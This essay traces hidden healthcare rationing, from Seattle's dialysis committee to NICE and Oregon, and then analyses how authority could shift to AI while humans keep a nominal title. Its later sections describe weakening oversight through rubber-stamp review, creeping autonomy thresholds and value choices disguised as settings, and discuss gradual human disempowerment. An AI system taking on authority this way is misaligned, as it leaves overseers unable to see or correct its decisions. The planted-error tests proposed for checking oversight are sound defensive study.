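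On the doctors' advice, the committee excluded children and anyone over 45. It then excluded people from outside Washington State because their taxes had not paid for the research. It also considered factors such as age, sex, income, number of dependants, education, occupation and emotional stability. In one meeting that Alexander reconstructed with the members' help, they had two places for five candidates. They noted that a housewife couldn't afford to move to Seattle and that a businessman was active in his church. One member thought that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than a widow with six. They chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. Alexander advised future candidates to father many children, throw away all their money and fall ill when few other men were dying of the same disease.

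The committee did only a small part of the rationing, though it got most of the attention. Doctors at the time considered only about one in fifty people dying of kidney failure suitable for dialysis. Patients also had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. Sanford describes a television documentary in which a small town raises the money for a young milkman through pancake breakfasts and radio appeals, while a war veteran who doesn't want his neighbours' charity withdraws his application, so nobody has to vote against him.

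Scribner's team had earlier taken what Alexander calls "cloak-and-dagger measures" to keep the treatment out of the newspapers, because other doctors were begging them to take more patients. Her article ended the secrecy, and the committee's standards soon caused more anger than the shortage of machines. In a 1967 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the members of judging people by a "middle-class suburban value system". They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. More than forty years later, draft federal guidance on sharing out ventilators in a pandemic cited the "public firestorm" over Seattle and rejected ranking patients by their overall worth to society.

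The Seattle program therefore hid the judges' identities and much of their reasoning, but not the fact that some patients would die for lack of a dialysis machine. The committee resembled the aresponsible agencies that Calabresi and Bobbitt described. As they would expect, it lost credibility once outsiders could see which people it preferred.

The committee stopped choosing patients before Congress acted, though Congress often gets the credit for making it unnecessary. Sanford dates the end to 1971, when state funds, private insurance and donations could pay for everyone doctors referred. According to the university's magazine, it came in 1967 because home dialysis had freed beds at the centre.

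### Congress pays for the kidneys

Elsewhere in the country, patients kept dying because they couldn't pay. In October 1972 the United States extended Medicare, its public insurance for the elderly, to cover more than 90 percent of the population if their kidneys failed permanently. According to a popular story, this happened because Shep Glazer, a 43-year-old father of two, had himself connected to a dialysis machine in front of a House committee in November 1971.

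Rettig (1991), in *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement*, calls this a myth. Glazer's session lasted perhaps five minutes, because the attending doctor clamped the lines when his heart went into a dangerous rhythm. The few members present were thinking about national health insurance, and a staff member recalled that the parent of a child with haemophilia had impressed them far more. The provision began as an amendment on the Senate floor on a Saturday morning in September 1972. Senators passed it 52 to 3, with 45 absent, after about half an hour of debate.

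The crucial argument had taken place among the staff. Jay Constantine asked why kidney patients should come before people with cancer. James Mongan, a physician, answered that only a lack of money kept kidney patients from surviving, and suggested treating the programme as a pilot for wider insurance against catastrophic illness. Rettig still thinks that identified lives mattered, because years of publicity about particular patients, together with the growing number on dialysis, made the problem impossible to ignore.

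Rettig (1976), in *Valuing Lives*, found that everyone in the long debate understood how important it was to pay for treatment, but few people outside government knew what it would cost. The amendment's sponsor, Senator Vance Hartke, told colleagues to expect a cost of about $75 million in the first full year, relying largely on figures from campaigners for treatment. Government actuaries privately estimated between $100 million and $500 million. Neither they nor the congressional staff took Hartke's numbers seriously, but nobody challenged the numbers in public. The programme cost $229 million in 1974 and $23.9 billion in 2007, when it covered 437,000 patients.

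The new money also changed who counted as a suitable patient. Stanford Medicine notes that doctors first assumed dialysis would suit only people under 54 with no other severe illness. The median patient on the Medicare programme was later over 64. Better equipment explains some of this change, but the original age limit was probably not purely medical, because it moved so far after Medicare agreed to pay.

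Congress continued to ration care when it rescued the kidney patients, but the people who went without were not dying in front of a committee. The same law extended Medicare to disabled people only after they had been eligible for disability benefits for two years. Sanford quotes Mongan's recollection that this was "a kind of Darwinian cost-cutting mechanism", since half of them died before the two years were up. His figure may be rough, but he was plain that the delay saved money through these deaths. Negotiators also dropped a benefit that would have paid for outpatient drugs, and the Senate's chief negotiator used that loss to argue for keeping the kidney coverage.

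### Britain's unsuitable patients

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had a budget but no selection committee or published limit on dialysis, and it treated far fewer people than its neighbours. Halper (1985), in *Life and Death in a Welfare State*, reports that in 1982 Britain treated about 160 kidney patients per million people, while France, West Germany and Italy treated between 234 and 250. Almost all of the shortfall was among people who were over 45 or had another disease such as diabetes.

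Halper traces the limit to the early 1960s, when the health ministry saw that dialysis was reliable, lifesaving and expensive. It wanted a small programme that doctors would endorse, so it turned to committees of eminent physicians. They recommended a few excellent units at teaching hospitals and gave little thought to how many patients would need treatment. Halper does not question their integrity. In 1971 the ministry handed the units to regional authorities without special money to expand them. The ministry never adopted a formal national policy on whom to treat.

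British patients could not see a kidney specialist unless another doctor referred them, so general practitioners and hospital consultants could turn a patient away before any kidney specialist heard of the case. The economist Henry Aaron and the physician William Schwartz studied the results in *The Painful Prescription* (1984), which compared British and American hospitals. Britain treated chronic kidney failure at less than half the American rate. Aaron and Schwartz described doctors telling older patients or their families that they could do nothing more than keep the patient comfortable. They thought many doctors had gradually adjusted their idea of good medicine to what the budget allowed, which spared them from constantly noticing that they were withholding treatment because of money.

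Even the official estimate of need hid part of the shortage. Planners usually quoted 40 new patients per million people each year. Critics pointed out that this figure left out anyone under 5 or over 60 and anyone with a complicating disease. American specialists put the need at about 100 per million. As in the earlier example of 100 patients and 60 machines, a region that met its target would appear to have almost no shortage.

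Doctors defended their refusals as clinical judgement, but they disagreed about whom to refuse. In one study that Halper cites, 25 British kidney specialists each had to reject 10 of 40 imaginary patients. They were unanimous about only 13, all of whom they accepted. Six of the patients they rejected most often were based on real people whom doctors had treated successfully. Some criteria had little medical basis. One respected specialist claimed in 1967 that patients needed paid work to do well on dialysis, because few people wished "to live on charity". Another, Stanley Shaldon, stressed average intelligence. He had set out his selection criteria in 1966, according to UK Kidney History's *Starting and stopping dialysis*, so doctors were not hiding these standards from one another.

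Doctors hid the limits on dialysis from some patients. "Some of us have to tell lies to older patients," the kidney specialist A. J. Wing told *The Times* in 1980. He said doctors blamed the patient's heart, partly to comfort the patient and partly themselves. Other specialists protested publicly about the limits, and in 1981 *The Lancet* complained that economic necessity dictated clinical decisions, though this was not always apparent. Most patients still accepted refusal quietly. Some of those who complained got the decision reversed, which is hard to explain if dialysis would really have harmed them.

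Treatment then expanded, which allows a rough version of the test proposed earlier, in which the number of "unsuitable" patients should fall as supply rises. British units took on 29.5 new patients per million people in 1982. By the early 2000s the UK Renal Registry, which collects data from the units, reported about 100. An ageing population, more diabetes and better technology all contributed, so the increase alone doesn't show how many earlier refusals were really about money. The comparison with Europe is stronger evidence, because France, West Germany and Italy were already accepting between 38 and 47 new patients per million in 1982 with the same technology.

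### NICE and the published price

In 1999 the British government set up the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health. If a new drug costs £60,000 more than existing treatment and gives the average patient two more QALYs, it costs £30,000 per QALY. For a quarter of a century NICE normally approved drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The range was public, though it came from the judgement of NICE's early committees and not from a vote.

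People objected to NICE's cost threshold when they could see whom it affected. In 2008 NICE proposed to refuse Sutent, a drug for advanced kidney cancer, because it cost too much. Newspapers took up the case of Jack Rosser, a 57-year-old patient, and critics said that NICE was sentencing him to die. Early the next year NICE introduced more generous rules for end-of-life treatments and approved the drug. Rosser's case changed the outcome despite the published threshold. But because the threshold was public, NICE had to change its rules in public, so other dying patients could benefit too.

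The standard threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. NICE announced the increase on 1 December 2025, and it applies to medicines under consideration from April 2026. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reported that this was the first formal rise since 1999. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. It already recommended 91 percent of the treatments it evaluated, and it can pay up to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare disease treatments.

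Ministers also took formal control of the threshold. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) describes a consultation in which 76 percent of the 203 respondents opposed removing NICE's duty to consult when ministers order a change. The government removed the duty anyway, arguing that the threshold is a matter of public policy that elected politicians should decide. According to Fiske and Tetlock, politicians prefer to pass such decisions to someone else. Taking control was probably easier in this case because the first decision was to spend more on new drugs.

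Even a published threshold can hide trade-offs. Prices in Britain nearly doubled between 1999 and 2025, so governments that left the threshold alone let its real value fall by almost half without having to announce a cut. (NICE did allow higher prices for some severe diseases in the meantime.) The threshold also doesn't show the effect on patients who lose services when the NHS pays for a new drug. The economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS could produce an extra QALY for about £13,000 by spending on existing services. If that is right, when NICE approves a drug at £35,000 per QALY, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs for each one the drug provides. Economists dispute the estimate, but nobody can identify the patients who lose out, whatever the true number is.

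### Oregon puts everything on a list

Oregon went further than Britain and tried to publish the whole order of priority. In 1987 its legislature stopped paying for most transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people. It expected about thirty patients to need a transplant over the next two years, and it wanted to spend the money on care for about 1,500 pregnant women instead. That December Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died while his family was trying to raise about $100,000 for a bone marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who presided over the state senate, defended the policy by arguing that any money for transplants would come from people the public never saw.

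Oregon responded to the outcry by making its rationing more explicit. Under a 1989 law, a commission would rank treatments by priority, and the legislature would pay for as many as the budget allowed, starting from the top. Legislators could change how far down the list funding went, but they could not reorder it. This separated the first-order decision from the second-order one, as many health systems do, but it put both in a document anyone could read.

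The commission's first list, in 1990, ranked more than 1,600 treatments largely by cost-effectiveness. The physician David Hadorn pointed out that it placed dental caps just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. Caps are cheap, so the same money can help many more people, but hardly anyone was willing to defend the result. The commission started again with broad categories that favoured lifesaving treatment, then moved individual items by hand until the order looked reasonable. Federal officials rejected the plan in 1992 for discriminating against disabled people, and approved a revised version the next year.

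The list rationed care much less than either its supporters or its critics expected. In *The Oregon Health Plan and the Political Paradox of Rationing* (1999), the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs, Theodore Marmor and Jonathan Oberlander concluded that it had saved only about 2 percent of the programme's costs in its first five years. The benefits were in some ways more generous than before, and doctors sometimes provided treatments that fell below the line. The plan also extended Medicaid to more than 100,000 additional people, and the share of Oregonians without insurance fell by over a third.

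So explicit rationing came with wider coverage in Oregon, at least at first. Being explicit may have helped widen coverage, because a legislator who wanted to cut the budget had to say which treatments would go, and raising cigarette taxes was easier. But the expansion was always part of the plan, and it began in good economic times. When money ran short in 2003, the state kept the list and raised premiums for newer members, about half of whom soon lost their coverage. In 2008 the state had room for about 10,000 more people and some 90,000 applied, so it held a lottery.

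Under its current agreement with the federal government, Oregon is due to stop using the list to limit Medicaid benefits at the start of 2027. The public ranking has lasted more than thirty years, but this is weak evidence against the idea that openness is unstable, because it survived partly by excluding so little care. The state saved more by limiting how many people it insured.

### The managed care revolt

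In the 1980s most insured Americans could go to almost any doctor and expect their insurer to pay. As premiums rose sharply, employers moved their staff into managed care, in which the insurer limits which doctors patients can see and checks whether treatments are necessary. In *Managed Care*, the economist Alain Enthoven (1999) reports that the share of employees with traditional insurance fell from 71 percent in 1988 to 14 percent in 1998.

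Orentlicher (2015) recalls in *Cost Containment and Cost Shifting* that insurers said managed care would cut waste while preserving access and quality. Enthoven says that neither employers nor insurers wanted to emphasize the limits on patients' choice of doctor. He helped develop the idea of managed care and still supported it, so he had no obvious reason to make it look dishonest. A study at his university found that in California only doctors decided whether a treatment was "medically necessary". But these doctors worked for the insurer and were not treating the patient, and insurers have since handed part of this job to algorithms.

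Managed care held down costs, and health spending was about the same share of the American economy in 1998 as in 1993. But patients noticed when they had to change doctors or an insurer refused a procedure. In a 1999 survey, 87 percent of doctors said their patients had experienced such refusals in the previous two years. When insurers tried to send mothers home within a day of an uncomplicated birth, 25 states and the federal government passed laws that generally required them to cover two days, although studies had not settled whether the shorter stay was harmful. Insurers then abandoned many of their most effective limits, and by 1999 premiums for large employers were rising by 9 or 10 percent a year.

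Orentlicher (2003) argues in *The Rise and Fall of Managed Care* that this was a predictable "tragic choices" phenomenon, in which society hid its rationing inside managed care until the public discovered it and rebelled. Insurers then raised deductibles, the amounts patients pay before their insurance starts. They no longer had to refuse anyone, because patients facing a large bill stayed away on their own. Orentlicher counts this as another form of implicit rationing and notes that Calabresi and Bobbitt listed it as one in 1978.

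Enthoven instead blames the lack of choice. About 42 percent of people with insurance from an employer had no choice of plan, and surveys typically found that they were twice as likely to be dissatisfied as people who had one. He believes there was no revolt at Stanford, where staff could choose a plan and keep the savings from a cheaper one. Stanford's plans had limits too, but the lack of a revolt there isn't clear evidence against Orentlicher, because people who pick a restrictive plan for its lower price usually know that it is restrictive. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of choice from the effect of openness.

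Enthoven also suspected that doctors and patients were "revolting at the very idea of limits", in which case candour would not have helped. In one episode that supports him, insurers refused to pay for bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer. They correctly called the treatment experimental, but by then people assumed that "experimental" meant expensive. Some insurers lost enormous lawsuits, and the federal government made its employees' insurers cover the treatment. Randomized trials later failed to show that it worked.

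Orentlicher's case for a cycle is also weaker than the word "predictable" suggests, since he made it after the revolt had happened. In 2015, when Harvard professors were protesting about their share of medical bills, he thought that Americans were rebelling against deductibles too and that insurers would probably need a new way to hide rationing. The protests had little effect. According to the health research organization KFF, high-deductible plans covered 24 percent of insured workers in 2015 and 27 percent in 2024. These plans are also an odd example of concealment, because the deductible is printed in the policy. The care that patients go without is still hidden, and nobody counts it.

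### What doctors admit

Histories tend to record the dramatic cases of rationing. To find out how common it is, researchers have to ask doctors, who may not want to admit to it. In 2012, researchers tried to get round this by leaving the word "rationing" out of a survey they mailed to 3,872 randomly selected American physicians. The survey listed ten services and asked how often the doctors had refrained from using each because of its cost to the health system, even when it would have been best for the patient. Of the 2,541 who replied (65.6 percent), 53.1 percent said they had done so at least once in the previous six months.

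Most of this rationing was fairly undramatic. The doctors most often withheld prescription drugs (48.3 percent) and MRI scans (44.5 percent). Only 10.9 percent had held back from sending a patient to intensive care, and most of those who rationed a service did so less than once a month.

The same survey included an experiment on the word "ration". Each doctor received one of three versions of a statement about their daily care of patients. When it said that they had a responsibility to exercise "wise financial resource stewardship", 88 percent agreed. When it mentioned promoting "cost consciousness", 81 percent agreed. When it said that they had a responsibility to ration, only 22 percent did.

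The word "rationing" is clearly unpopular, but the three statements differ slightly in meaning. A doctor can be a good steward by cancelling a useless test, which doesn't harm the patient, while rationing means withholding something useful. Some doctors were probably objecting to the act and not just the word. But more than half of the sample had recently done what the other part of the survey described, so at least some of those who rejected the responsibility must have been doing it anyway.

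The American questions came from an earlier survey by Samia Hurst and colleagues of internists in Norway, Switzerland, Italy and Britain. Of the 656 doctors who responded, a response rate of 43 percent, 56.3 percent said they had rationed. The pattern was much the same as in the United States, with 40.9 percent withholding scans and 13.7 percent withholding intensive care. The totals are strikingly close, given that these countries pay for medicine in very different ways.

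Neither survey established whether the patients knew. De Ruijter, Lingsma and colleagues asked doctors about this in *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands* (2021). They call rationing hidden when the doctor tells the patient about neither the limit nor the reason for it. Of the 203 doctors in internal medicine who completed their questionnaire, 129 had prescribed a cheaper treatment when a more effective but more expensive one was available. When asked how often they told the patient, 32 doctors (about a quarter of those asked) said never and 16 said always.

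The Dutch survey is the most relevant but also the weakest, because only 18 percent of invited doctors took part. Doctors interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. A cautious way to compare the surveys is to assume that no doctor who didn't reply had ever rationed anything.

| Survey | Response rate | Doctors who admitted rationing | Minimum share of all doctors invited |
|---|---|---|---|
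| United States, 2012 | 65.6% | 53.1%, in the past six months | 35% |
| Four European countries | 43% | 56.3%, in the past six months | 24% |
| Netherlands, 2021 | 18% | 64%, ever | 11% |

The true figures are almost certainly higher than these minimums. But on the same assumption, the Dutch survey shows only that about 3 percent of the doctors invited ration without ever telling the patient, so it can't support a confident estimate of how common hidden rationing is.

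The surveys are also a poor guide to which doctors ration most. American doctors who worked in medical schools were less likely to report rationing than those in small practices, with odds about 0.4 times as high. In the Netherlands, doctors at academic hospitals were more likely to report it than those at general hospitals, with odds 17 times as high, though the plausible range was 6 to 48. The two countries may really differ, or the Dutch result may come from an unusual group of volunteers.

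### Evidence of intent

A doctor who withholds a treatment without explaining why may be hiding the reason or may simply not think to mention it. The clearest evidence of intent comes from Britain, where Wing said that he and some colleagues lied, and he explained what they gained from it. His statement shows that some specialists deliberately hid the reason, but not how many did, and it offers little evidence about the ministry. Halper's account of what officials wanted in the 1960s relies largely on interviews two decades later, and he warns that hard data on their motives are missing.

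Other British doctors seem to have been mistaken. In one study, a general practitioner considered sixteen imaginary patients and thought that "under present circumstances" a dialysis unit would probably accept none of them. Halper notes that scarcity had not been so extreme for years. A patient of this doctor would have received an honest but wrong answer and died because of a limit that no longer existed. The doctor was not concealing anything, but had formed this belief during years when others kept the limits vague.

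Surveys will miss this kind of rationing because doctors can report only what they recognize. A doctor who has come to believe that dialysis is bad for the elderly, as Aaron and Schwartz thought many had, can truthfully answer that they never ration it. Self-reports therefore work best for rationing that doctors are aware of and find tolerable, such as choosing a slightly less effective drug, and may undercount the decisions that an institution has disguised most successfully.

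The Dutch answers suggest that doctors' silence about rationing is often not a deliberate policy. About 73 percent of the doctors agreed to some extent that they should explain when they withhold a treatment because of its cost, yet few of those who rationed always explained. The reasons may include embarrassment and ignorance of costs, which half of the doctors rarely felt well enough informed to discuss.

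The most consistent finding across the histories and surveys is that people faced with these decisions usually want someone else to make them. Seattle's doctors handed the choice to seven laypeople, and Britain's ministry left it to doctors. Dutch doctors commented that policymakers should decide, and in an American survey that de Ruijter and colleagues cite, 70 percent of neurologists wanted any rationing to happen away from the bedside.

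## The argument that authority could pass to AI in disguise

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues that people who want someone else to make their hardest decisions should sometimes give them to a machine. When every option sacrifices some value, Danaher says, people cope by persuading themselves that they are sacrificing nothing, by accepting responsibility, or by delegating. Delegating to another person only moves the distress to them, as when Facebook pays moderators to look at the worst material on its platform, but a machine presumably feels no distress. Nobody may then be responsible for the outcome. Danaher thinks this can be good, because it is often unfair to blame anyone for a choice with no right answer.

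Danaher wants institutions to discuss openly whether to delegate such a decision before they do so. But an institution could skip the discussion and keep telling the public that people decide. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. People treat human authority over some decisions as a sacred value.
2. Using AI for those decisions saves money or gives better results.
3. Openly trading human authority for those gains would provoke outrage.
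4. So institutions that want the gains will keep a human's title on the decision and move the substance to the machine.

The claim about gains has the most support. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that AI systems work without rest, are easy to copy and can apply policies more consistently than officials do. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that don't.

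There is less evidence that human authority is sacred. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that many people already feel threatened by AI encroaching on what they had regarded as sacred human territory, but he doesn't measure what they would accept in exchange. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, from the White House's policy framework to state legislation. Voters who like this rule may hold human judgement sacred, or they may simply expect a person to catch the machine's mistakes. If they care only about mistakes, they should drop the demand once a machine makes fewer alone than with a person checking it.

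The claim about outrage is drawn by analogy from the story of Robert, the hospital administrator. That story involved no machine, so experiments on how people react to machine decisions are a better test of the claim.

The last step is also an inference. Health systems have hidden trade-offs between lives and money, so it seems reasonable to expect some institutions to hide trade-offs that involve authority. But an institution that fears outrage can also give up the savings or try to win the public over. At most, the argument can show that some institutions will disguise such trade-offs, mainly where the gains are large and exposure is unlikely.

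### How the substance could move

A hypothetical welfare office decides 10,000 applications for hardship payments each month. Its 20 reviewers each spend 150 hours a month on files, or 18 minutes per application. The office buys an AI system that reads each file and recommends whether to pay. The office's managers could then move authority to the system in several ways while the reviewers keep their title. Each of these ways extends something researchers have described.

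The managers could call the system "decision support". That would be accurate if reviewers studied each file and consulted the system as they might consult a colleague. But Park's list of what organisations want from such systems includes sorting cases, proposing options and condensing long documents, and any of these can settle an application before a reviewer opens it. If the summary leaves out a letter from the applicant's landlord, a reviewer who reads only the summary can't consider the letter. Park argues that once recommendations come with plausible reasons and fit the time managers have, decision support begins to work as "delegated judgement".

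The label may have been accurate when the office adopted it, but the office can keep using it after replacing the system it described. Tech Policy Press's *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* says that earlier government systems flagged risks or ranked options for officials who visibly made the decision, so a human reviewer did preserve accountability.

The managers could also keep the sign-off and cut the time for it. With 5 reviewers instead of 20, each application gets four and a half minutes and still carries a person's signature. Aghion and Tirole's formula for a subordinate's real authority is (1 − *E*) × *e*. Here the system is the subordinate, *E* is the share of files that reviewers investigate properly, and *e* is the share on which the system makes an informed recommendation. Suppose *e* is 98 percent. If *E* falls from 50 to 5 percent, the system's share of real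 authority rises from 49 to 93 percent.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that supervision can become a rubber stamp in this way, especially under pressure, when the machine supplies the options and the default. They say that reviewers need time, information, incentives and real engagement to contest its output, but acknowledge that evidence of actual delegation is uneven. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the system must not hurt a reviewer's career when managers count completed cases. If writing up an override takes 40 minutes, a reviewer at the welfare office falls nearly nine files behind with each disagreement.

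Shorter reviews can be sensible if the system is good. They become a disguise when managers know reviewers barely look at the files, but the office still tells applicants that an official has considered their case carefully.

A slower route is to raise a threshold in small steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people approve individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable groups, and supervise the rest less closely. This is good advice, but someone can later change the value threshold. If the office lets the system decide payments under $500 on its own and raises the limit by 10 percent every quarter, the limit passes $3,300 within five years. It grows nearly sevenfold without anyone having to propose an increase that large, and each step looks too small to debate.

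Finally, the office could present a value choice as a technical setting. Suppose its managers think that wrongly refusing an eligible person is *k* times as bad as paying an ineligible one. They should then refuse an application only if the probability that the person is ineligible exceeds

*k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

The cut-off is 0.8 if *k* is 4 and 0.5 if *k* is 1. An engineer who lowers the "confidence threshold" from 0.8 to 0.5 has decided that refusing a family in need is no worse than overpaying someone else. Few ministers would want to announce that decision, but people might see the change as only a software update.

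Some of these choices happen outside the office. Park found that vendors' training changes how their models rank the interests of different groups, and that customers can't undo this with better instructions. The office's managers remain responsible for priorities they didn't choose and may not know about.

Software can also make value choices easier to see. Danaher discusses the risk scores that some American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants. Researchers showed that such scores can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Defenders of algorithms reply that human judges face the same conflict and settle it vaguely in their heads, while a programmer has to write the compromise down. A written cut-off, such as 0.8, could be published. But Danaher notes that designers can also build systems that weigh values in ways nobody can read, and he thinks this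 is sometimes better for tragic choices.

### What a 2 percent override rate means

Suppose the office reports that its reviewers changed 200 of the system's 10,000 recommendations last month, or 2 percent. A critic can cite this as proof that the reviewers are rubber-stamping, and the director can cite it as proof that the system is right 98 percent of the time, because the figure is consistent with both.

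*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets out the vocabulary. A hit is a wrong recommendation that the reviewer rejects, and a false alarm is a sound one that the reviewer rejects. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells the two kinds of recommendation apart, while response bias is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting anything. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

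share changed = *r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *f*.

The office knows only that the left side is 0.02. With three unknowns on the right, very different offices can report the same number.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones changed | Sound ones changed | Total changed | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 200 | 190 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Weaker system, deferential reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 900 |
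| Weaker system, reviewers who change files at random | 1,000 | 20 | 180 | 200 | 980 |

A higher override rate wouldn't necessarily be better. Reviewers who changed 10 percent of decisions at random would look far more independent, but they would also overturn many more sound decisions.

Planted errors can distinguish these offices. An office could take 100 files on which a panel has already settled the right answer, attach wrong recommendations, and mix them into the month's work. It would have to intercept the results before they reached any applicant. Careful reviewers would correct about 95 of the 100, deferential ones about 10, and random ones about 2. Deferential reviewers might by chance correct as few as 4 or as many as 16, still far below 95.

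If the office also plants files with recommendations known to be sound, it can measure *f* and work out how often the system is really wrong:

*r* = (0.02 − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*).

For the deferential office, *h* is 0.10 and *f* is about 0.011, which gives an error rate of roughly 10 percent. Measuring *f* takes many more files, because these reviewers change only about one sound recommendation in ninety. The formula fails for the random office because *h* and *f* are equal, so its reviewers' changes contain no information about the system.

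*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* already recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong, and testing them on such cases too would be a small step. A glitch at a child-welfare hotline once created a similar test by showing staff some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them grounds to disagree. Reviewers who see only a machine's summary might do worse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research on human oversight as mixed.

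Planted errors can test reviewers only on questions that have a right answer, and no panel can say for certain whether an applicant's sister could reasonably be expected to help with the rent. They also don't show what the director knew or why reviewers fail. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer who lets 90 planted errors through may lack the information to spot them, or may have spotted them and been afraid to slow the queue.

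### Disguise, drift and open transfer

What the director knew matters because the same loss of control can happen in different ways. In a disguised transfer, some of those responsible recognize that real authority has moved and describe it as something else. In unnoticed drift, nobody recognizes the change while it happens. In an open transfer, the institution announces the change and people accept it as a transfer of authority. These definitions imply that each case should leave different evidence, but that inference still needs testing.

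If the welfare office has disguised a transfer of authority to AI, its private plans should contradict its public statements. The staffing budget might allow four and a half minutes per file while letters to applicants promise full consideration. Managers would resist a test with planted errors, or would run it and keep the results to themselves. They would probably also avoid writing much down.

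If authority has drifted to AI without deliberate concealment, private and public accounts of who decides should match, and both should be wrong. Managers would readily agree to a test and be dismayed by the results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that gradual losses of control will be hard to prevent because people might not notice them until they have already ceded authority. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, suggested that AI could increasingly cause people's actions while leaving them with a false sense of being the cause. For example, a reviewer who reads an AI's recommendation, looks for support in the file and finds some may sincerely report having decided the case.

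An open transfer should leave an obvious trace, such as a law that gives the decision to the system and a decision letter without an official's name. It also tests the argument's premises, because if governments openly hand over decisions that people supposedly hold sacred and meet no outrage, institutions have little reason to disguise such transfers.

An office moves from drift to disguise when its director reads the results of the planted errors and files them away. A director who suspects what the test would show and decides not to run it is harder to classify. Danaher observes that people sometimes have an incentive to ignore the tragedy in their choices, and they could have a similar incentive to ignore a loss of authority.

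### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues give the best-known account of how people could lose influence in small steps. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. About 60 percent of American national income pays for labour, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI takes over most of this work, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens.

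They also think that losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Eventually, politicians might ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, while people still vote and "nominally" hold sovereignty.

Kulveit and colleagues think authority could pass to AI if people and institutions simply follow their local incentives, without anyone hiding anything or any AI seeking power. They therefore mostly predict drift, and come closest to describing disguise when they discuss remedies. Rules that require human oversight sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to feel this pressure "regardless of the spirit, or letter,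 of the law". A company that must keep a human reviewer could comply most cheaply by giving the reviewer less time, though this is an inference from their argument.

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, calls the argument smart but unconvincing. It asks when humans were ever in control, and it expects checks and balances to last because AIs in China and America are unlikely to collude. But the argument Kulveit and colleagues make doesn't depend on collusion. The question about control is a stronger objection, because no one has ever steered a whole economy, so it is hard to say how much control humanity could lose. A loss of control is easier to identify in a single office, where an auditor can check who decided last year's applications and who decides this year's.

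*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, argues in more detail that the convincing versions of the story either need AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few humans holding most of the power. People would still own capital when their labour was worthless. The leaders of the dominant countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control, and are few enough to coordinate. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

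This criticism suggests that the argument about disguise needs correcting, because much of the real authority the welfare office's reviewers lose may go to the director who sets the cut-off and the vendor who trains the model. The public would then be wrong about which humans decide, as well as about how much the machine does.

The notes also argue that a gradual loss gives people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help. This is true only if they can see the loss happening. An office's reviewers could go from careful to deferential while its reported override rate stays at 2 percent every month, so the reports would give no warning.

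*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, answers such objections. It criticizes people for relying on each part of society to rescue the others. When told that workers will lose economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state may stop looking after them, they reply that democratic culture will restrain it. Each reply is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture all become weaker safeguards as they depend less on humans. The essay adds that companies or governments will probably build the most capable AI, so it may serve them rather than the individual user. It also describes colleagues "flinching" from the argument, which may be accurate but isn't evidence that the argument is right.

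Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss but leave out feedback that would slow it. He thinks people will resist, as the Luddites did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and he points to strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects countries to diverge because their laws and labour markets differ. This is a strong objection to any scenario in which people accept mass unemployment without resistance.

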